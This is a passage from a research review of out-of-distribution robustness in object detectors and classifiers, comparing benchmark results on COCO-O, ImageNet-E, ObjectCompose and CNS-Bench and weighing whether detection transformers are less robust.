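In the controlled runs, ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1K barely improves effective robustness over no pretraining. ImageNet-21K, a larger version with many more categories, raises it by 1.6 points over ImageNet-1K. SwAV, which learns from ImageNet-1K without labels, lowers it by 1.5. The lack of labels probably doesn't explain the drop, because MoCo v2, which also learns without labels, lowers it by only 0.23.

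Objects365 is a detection dataset, so the whole detector can train on it before COCO. This gives the highest COCO-O score of the pretraining runs but also a much higher COCO score, and effective robustness rises by only 0.7 points, and by 0.04 in RetinaNet. Mao and colleagues conclude that more data helps both when pretraining the backbone and when training the whole detector. Their results support this for the backbone, but only weakly for the whole detector.

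The ranking of 53 detectors contains much larger differences:

| Detector | Backbone | Extra data | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | EVA | Yes | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.86 |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | Yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.89 |
| DETA | Swin-L | Yes | 62.9 | 48.5 | +20.15 |
| DINO | Swin-L | Yes | 58.5 | 42.1 | +15.76 |
| GRiT | ViT-H | Yes | 60.4 | 42.9 | +15.72 |
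| CBNetV2 | Swin-L | Yes | 59.1 | 39.0 | +12.36 |
| DyHead | Swin-L | Yes | 56.2 | 35.3 | +10.00 |
| ViTDet | ViT-H | No | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.89 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | No | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.82 |

ViTDet is the most robust of the 36 detectors that used only the standard training data. Of the 17 that used extra data, 15 are more robust than ViTDet. Extra data is strongly associated with robustness, but the ranking can't show how much of the difference it caused, because most of these detectors also have large backbones and newer designs. GRiT and ViTDet are the closest to a matched pair, with the same type of backbone but different designs. GRiT, which used extra data, is 7.8 points more robust.

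It is also unclear whether robustness depends on the amount of training data or the kind. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, cite earlier evidence that training classifiers on a random part of a dataset changes their accuracy but not their effective robustness. If detectors behave the same way, EVA may owe its lead more to the variety of its training images than to their number. Mao and colleagues warn that the largest models may have been trained on pictures like COCO-O's.

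### Augmentation and robust training

Altering the training images can help almost as much as changing the backbone. When Faster R-CNN trains partly on photographs repainted in other styles, its COCO-O score rises from 16.4 to 20.4 and its effective robustness from −0.41 to +4.12, while its COCO score falls by 0.7 mAP. That is almost the effective robustness of the version with a PVTv2-B2 backbone. On ImageNet-E, training on stylised images made a classifier worse. The two results are compatible, since a detector that relies less on texture should do better on drawings, which have little texture.

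MixUp, which blends two training images into one, also helps. When Mao and colleagues removed it from the training of YOLOX-S, a small, fast detector, the COCO-O score fell from 19.8 to 17.7. Removing random colour changes lowered the score by only 0.3. Longer training did not make detectors more robust, and the team suggests that the COCO gains it brings may come from over-fitting.

Two methods use adversarial images in training. Det-AdvProp, which aims to improve ordinary accuracy, raises EfficientDet-D1 from 22.0 to 22.9 on COCO-O and from 40.2 to 40.8 on COCO. RobustDet, a defence against attacks, lowers the older detector SSD from 18.7 to 13.7 on COCO-O and from 42.0 to 31.0 on COCO. Mao and colleagues conclude that such detectors generalise poorly. However, SSD's effective robustness hardly changes (from −0.18 to −0.28), so RobustDet seems to make SSD worse in general, with little extra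 loss on unusual pictures.

### Are detection transformers less robust?

The paper's most disputed finding is about detection transformers. A conventional detector evaluates many overlapping candidate boxes. During training, several candidates near an object can all count as correct, so the detector has to remove duplicates from its output. DETR, the first detection transformer, instead uses a fixed set of learned "queries", each of which can detect one object. Training matches each real object with exactly one query, so the detector learns not to produce duplicates.

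With ResNet-50 backbones, DETR has an effective robustness of −1.82 and its successor Deformable DETR −1.49. Both still beat Faster R-CNN on raw COCO-O score, scoring 17.1 and 18.5 against its 16.4. Most of DETR's lead comes from images of bad weather, and it does slightly worse than Faster R-CNN on sketches, cartoons and handmade objects. A fairer comparison is with detectors that have the same backbone and similar COCO scores, such as HTC and the ResNet-50 version of DyHead, which score 19.1 and 19.3 on COCO-O, about two points more than DETR.

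DETR therefore seems less robust than its peers, but the gap is no larger than the effect of other design choices. Faster R-CNN with the NAS-FPN neck or SwAV pretraining falls just as far below the line.

Mao and colleagues suspect that one-to-one matching or the learned queries depend too heavily on the training data, but they say the cause remains unsolved. Sparse R-CNN is a counterexample in their own results. It also uses one-to-one matching and learned starting boxes, but has an effective robustness of +0.41 with ResNet-50. An October 2026 review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, still repeats that DETR generalises poorly, possibly because of matching.

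Later experiments on driving scenes provide evidence about both suspected causes. In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime scenes, then tested them on similar scenes and on scenes at night, in rain and in fog. When they added one-to-many matching to the training of RF-DETR, a recent detection transformer, its average score rose only from 51.9 to 52.5. This is a partial test because they also kept the one-to-one matching, but it gives little support to the idea that matching is the main cause.

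The evidence about queries is somewhat stronger. In *DG-DETR*, Hwang, Han and Jeon (2025) changed how RT-DETR, another detection transformer, selects its queries, so that image style affects the selection less. This change alone raised RT-DETR's score from 17.7 to 20.9 on rainy nights and from 36.1 to 38.4 in fog. The score also rose from 59.4 to 60.6 in clear weather, so part of the gain is a general improvement in accuracy.

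The ranking is also evidence against a general weakness in detection transformers, since two of them, DETA and DINO, are among the five most robust detectors. Their Swin-L backbones and extra data help, but CBNetV2 and DyHead, which have more conventional designs, also use Swin-L and extra data and are less robust. This does not prove that the transformer design is better, because the extra data may differ. DETA went back to one-to-many matching, while DINO kept one-to-one matching.

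Newer detection transformers vary widely in robustness. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, RF-DETR beat the recent conventional detector YOLOv12 in every condition, with 33.5 against 22.4 on rainy nights, while a version of RT-DETR scored 16.9. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines from drones and ground robots, RF-DETR and Faster R-CNN likewise kept most of their accuracy under changed conditions, while most versions of RT-DETR and YOLO lost more. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) found that DETR itself did better than Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 when a fifth of each image was covered, which COCO-O doesn't test separately.

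Zhang and colleagues also found that, as conditions worsened, the detection transformers they studied rarely confused one category with another but missed more objects. RF-DETR missed 8.6% of objects in clear daytime scenes and 28.6% in fog. Conventional detectors can fail in the same way. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects from COCO on new backgrounds and tested five detectors, three of them detection transformers. All five missed more objects, and Faster R-CNN had the largest relative increase.

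## How have other researchers used the two benchmarks, and do the findings hold?

EVA, the best detector in the 2023 ranking by Mao and colleagues, scored 57.8 mAP on COCO-O. In *DINOv3* (August 2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta reached 66.4 with a vision transformer, also called DINOv3, that has 7 billion parameters and learned from images without labels or captions. They kept its parameters fixed and trained only a detector with 100 million parameters on top of it, first on Objects365 and then on COCO.

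The team compared it with systems whose backbones were trained along with the detector. PEspatial, another Meta backbone, scored 64.0 on COCO-O. EVA-02, a smaller successor to EVA, scored 63.7 with a detector called Co-DETR.

### Scores on COCO-O since 2023

These results fit the earlier finding that the backbone matters more than the rest of the detector. Objects365 and COCO consist almost entirely of photographs, so DINOv3's detector can't have learned much about tattoos or origami from them, and most of that knowledge must come from the backbone's pretraining. Siméoni and colleagues also list EVA-02 with an older Cascade head. Replacing Cascade with Co-DETR raises the COCO score from 64.1 to 65.4 but the COCO-O score only from 63.6 to 63.7.

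Model size explains less of the difference in COCO-O scores. EVA-02 has 300 million parameters and EVA has about a billion, yet with the Cascade head, EVA-02 matches EVA on COCO and beats it by 5.8 points on COCO-O.

*SAM 3* (2025) describes another Meta system, which finds and outlines everything that matches a short phrase. Used zero-shot, it scores 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O. The paper also lists two versions of OWLv2, an older detector that also takes phrases. One was trained partly on LVIS, which labels COCO's photographs with about 1,200 categories. That version scores higher on COCO (46.1 against 38.2) but much lower on COCO-O (23.9 against 42.4). If the training data is the main difference between the two, extra training on COCO's photographs removed most of the detector's robustness. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell similarly after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

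Smaller detectors vary widely on COCO-O. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) compares 15 open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever categories the user names. Six of them score between 45.0 and 47.2 on COCO but between 18.8 and 46.2 on COCO-O. The table lists four of these six below the larger systems. SAM 3's effective robustness is calculated from its two scores; the other values come directly from the papers.

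| Detector | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.8 |
| PEspatial with DETA | 65.3 | 64.0 | +34.7 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 | +34.3 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | +30.3 |
| RT-DETR-World-B | 47.2 | 46.2 | +24.9 |
| OV-DEIM-L | 45.9 | 43.3 | +22.7 |
| YOLO-Worldv2.1-L | 46.0 | 27.3 | +6.6 |
| YOLOEv8-L | 45.4 | 19.8 | −0.6 |

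OV-DEIM-L and YOLOEv8-L were trained on the same detection data and use the same text encoder, yet they differ by 23.5 points on COCO-O. The likely causes are therefore differences in the backbone, its pretraining and the design of the detector.

The finding that a larger backbone of the same design is more robust holds in three of the five families that *RT-DETR-World* covers. In the two YOLOE families, the largest detector is no more robust than the smallest.

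The suspicion that detection transformers are fragile has not held up well. Plain-DETR, DETA, Co-DETR, OV-DEIM and RT-DETR-World are all detection transformers. Zlotnikov and colleagues also ran their five detectors, including Deformable DETR, which had looked weak in 2023, on COCO-O, and each lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of its COCO score. So the detectors most people use still lose about half their score, whatever their design.

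In the same work, Zlotnikov and colleagues criticise COCO-O for changing several things at once. The five detectors they tested get almost identical scores on COCO-O, but on the team's own edited backgrounds and objects, the increase in missed objects ranges from 23.5% to 71.8%. COCO-O's single average score does not show such differences.

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) uses COCO-O to test whether a detector's uncertainty rises when it starts to fail. On images of tattoos, Faster R-CNN loses about 76% of its score and the detection transformer RT-DETRx about 69%. But the measured uncertainty of RT-DETRx and YOLOv8x rises only slightly, even where their accuracy falls sharply, so it would give users little warning of failure.

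### Has the gap closed?

The strongest systems no longer show the gap that COCO-O measured in 2023. DINOv3's detector scores 0.8 points higher on COCO-O than on COCO, whereas EVA scored 6.4 points lower.

DINOv3 may still be worse at finding objects in drawings than in photographs, despite its score of 66.4 on COCO-O, because COCO-O and COCO show different scenes. COCO-O has about 3.9 labelled objects per image, and only 1.6 in its tattoo pictures, compared with about 7.3 in COCO's validation images. Pictures with fewer objects are often easier, since the objects tend to be larger and overlap less. A detector that coped equally well with every style might therefore score much higher on COCO-O than on COCO.

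Artificially altered copies of COCO's photographs avoid this problem because the scenes stay the same. *GramLoop* (2026) tested the DINOv3 detector on two such sets. On COCO-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions, the detector scores 54.9, about a sixth below its COCO score. That is a big improvement on Faster R-CNN, which lost half of its score on COCO-C. On COCO-P, which has 17 perturbations modelled on real-world conditions, the DINOv3 detector scores 59.1. It still loses more than ten points on COCO-C, even though it loses nothing measurable on cartoons and tattoos.

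*GramLoop* also tries to improve the detector without further training. It runs a few layers of the backbone again and keeps most of the change only where the relations between parts of the image stay stable. The COCO-O score rises from 66.26 to 66.52, but computing time almost doubles. A gain of a quarter of a point is weak evidence of better robustness, especially since the paper gives confidence intervals for its gains on four other tests but not for this one, and one variant of the method scored slightly below the unmodified detector.

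### Drawings in the pretraining data

Mao and colleagues warned that the largest models may have trained on pictures like COCO-O's. If a model has trained on thousands of cartoon dogs, for example, another one is not out-of-distribution for it. The warning matters more now because DINOv3's backbone learned from 1.7 billion images, and the SAM 3 team widened its training data to cover more visual domains.

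Researchers have measured this effect in CLIP by removing such pictures and training again, though CLIP is a classifier and not a detector. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed images from LAION that were closer to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. It concluded that close resemblance was not enough to explain CLIP's strong results on unusual images. However, the filter worked picture by picture, so for a test sketch of a dog it could remove similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the training set. CLIP could still learn from those what a sketch looks like.

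*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) introduces a classifier that distinguishes natural images, which keep fine texture, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics. The researchers applied it to a 200-million-image version of LAION to make separate training sets of each kind, so they could find out how much of CLIP's success on renditions comes from renditions in its training data.

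*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares four training mixtures:

- mostly natural images;
- several domains, but not the one used for testing;
- natural images plus some classes from the test domain;
- several domains plus some classes from the test domain.

The test always used classes that the model had not seen in the test domain. CLIP did better when trained on diverse domains than when trained on fewer domains or on natural images alone.

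The CLIP studies suggest that training on varied styles helps, and that near-copies of the test pictures are not the main explanation. A detector with a high COCO-O score would then really find the tattooed dog, but the score would partly measure the breadth of its training data. The size of this effect is unknown for DINOv3, PEspatial and SAM 3, because none of these experiments included them.

### New backgrounds for ImageNet-E

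The main follow-up to ImageNet-E's background edits is *ObjectCompose*. It argues that guidance by wave frequencies can make a background busier or plainer but cannot specify a particular scene. *ObjectCompose* guides the edits with text instead. One model outlines the object, another writes a caption for the photograph, and a diffusion model redraws everything outside the outline to match a prompt. The prompt can be the caption, the name of the object, or a request for a coloured or textured background.

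The test compares these backgrounds with ImageNet-E's on 1,000 photographs. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for seven ordinary supervised classifiers, seven CLIP models and seven EVA-CLIP models. EVA-CLIP is a later version of CLIP with more stable large-scale training. For colours and textures, the paper reports the result for whichever prompt lowered accuracy the most.

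| Background | Supervised | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-E, simpler | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-E, more complex | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Prompt from caption | 6.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Coloured | 14.3 | 18.3 | 11.2 |
| Textured | 16.2 | 18.6 | 11.6 |

The effect of size holds up on the text-guided backgrounds, where the larger network loses less in each of the three pairs of supervised networks from the same family. Transformers, however, lose their advantage over ResNet-50. On average over the four text-guided, non-adversarial kinds of background (the fourth uses the object's name), ResNet-50 loses 7.4 points, while the transformers ViT-S and Swin-S lose 10.7 and 8.5. Both had lost less than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-E. *ObjectCompose* concludes that convolutional networks do better here, but part of its case rests on ViT-T, a very small transformer with the lowest accuracy of the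 seven networks.

CLIP again loses more points than the supervised classifiers on ImageNet-E's edits, but the gap is smaller this time, at about one and a half points. EVA-CLIP also learns from captions, yet it loses less than the supervised classifiers on coloured and textured backgrounds, so learning from captions can't by itself explain CLIP's weakness. Model size can't explain it by itself either, because the large L/14 version of CLIP loses 18.3 points on coloured backgrounds, while EVA-CLIP's L/14 loses 10.4.

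Generated test images may favor some of the models they are used to test. When the prompt simply names the object, CLIP's accuracy rises from 77.4% to 81.6%. *ObjectCompose* suggests that this happens because the diffusion model uses CLIP's text encoder, so it may generate backgrounds that suit CLIP.

Stylised and adversarial training do not prevent large losses of accuracy in these tests either. Two transformers with stylised training lose about 27 points of accuracy on coloured backgrounds and 30 on textured ones. Adversarially trained networks do better on adversarial backgrounds but still lose much of their accuracy on the others.

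*ObjectCompose* also claims that detectors resist background changes better than classifiers, but its results only partly support this. With textured backgrounds, the box score of Mask R-CNN falls from 58.0 to 45.8, a loss of about 21%, while the supervised classifiers lose about 17% of their accuracy. The detector holds up much better against adversarial backgrounds, but the attack targeted a classifier's weaknesses.

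### Styles and weather at graded strengths

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images to test shifts more like COCO-O's. The team used a diffusion model to generate pictures from 100 ImageNet classes in eight styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and pencil sketch, and six kinds of bad weather. Unlike ImageNet-E, CNS-Bench changes the appearance of the object itself. A strong change can make the object unrecognisable, so the team filtered out these images automatically. In a human check, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class.

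Every change comes in graded strengths, which an adjustable add-on to the diffusion model controls. For each shift, the team measures how much a classifier's error *E* grows with the strength *s*, relative to the growth for the old network AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{rCE} = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_s - E_0\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_s - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_0\right)}$$

$E_0$ is the error without the shift, and lower values of this relative corruption error are better.

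Among more than 40 classifiers, larger ones generally did better, but less consistently than on ImageNet-E. Within the DeiT3 family of transformers, relative error is 0.747 for the small model, 0.758 for medium, 0.610 for base, 0.574 for large and 0.582 for huge. Dünkel and colleagues note that larger models are also more accurate on ordinary images, which accounts for part of the gain.

The team compared ways of pretraining one transformer, ViT-B. Ordinary training on ImageNet-1K gives 0.926, and supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K lowers this to 0.722. Pretraining on ImageNet-1K without labels gives 0.636 with DINO (the first version, not the detector of the same name), 0.669 with MoCo-v3 and 0.732 with masked autoencoding. The team concludes that more labelled data helps and that learning without labels helps more. The second conclusion holds only for DINO and MoCo-v3, since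 masked autoencoding does slightly worse than ImageNet-21K pretraining. Masked autoencoding had beaten MoCo-v3 on ImageNet-E, so the best method seems to depend on the kind of change.

The training recipe may matter even more. DeiT3-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B but a more modern recipe, and it reaches 0.610 without any of this pretraining. A better recipe had a similar but smaller effect on ImageNet-E, where it cut ResNet-50's loss by a quarter. Some of the gain attributed to pretraining in these comparisons could therefore come from a weak baseline.

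CNS-Bench also found that model rankings can change with the strength of the image change. On paintings, ViT does better than the other architectures when the change is mild and worse when it is strong. A test that uses one fixed strength, as most of ImageNet-E's background edits do, can miss such reversals.

### Who uses the tests

COCO-O has become a regular test for new detectors. Besides the two Meta teams, *WeDetect* (2025) reports scores on it, alongside scores on COCO and a collection of 35 other detection datasets. Researchers also use it fairly consistently, since *GramLoop* and *RT-DETR-World* both calculate effective robustness with the original 0.45 formula. The formula's problem with different training data therefore affects both papers. RT-DETR-World was trained on COCO's photographs, unlike most of the detectors it is compared with, so their values do not share a baseline.

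ImageNet-E has influenced people who build other tests more than people who build models. Siméoni and colleagues compare DINOv3's smaller versions as classifiers on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and *LeVLJEPA* used ImageNet-9 to test backgrounds. One reason may be that ImageNet-E's milder edits no longer separate good classifiers very well. On the photographs in *ObjectCompose*, Swin-S loses less than one point with the more complex backgrounds.

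Later tests have extended this kind of editing. ImageNet-D (2024) generates the object as well as its background. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) changes the size and position of objects to test segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. It needs to inpaint a smaller area than ImageNet-E does, so there is less invented background to cause errors, and it uses a vision-language model to suggest what should fill that area.

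COUNTS (2025) follows COCO-O in testing object detectors on natural shifts. It has 14 of these shifts and more than 222,000 samples, and it also tests multimodal language models.
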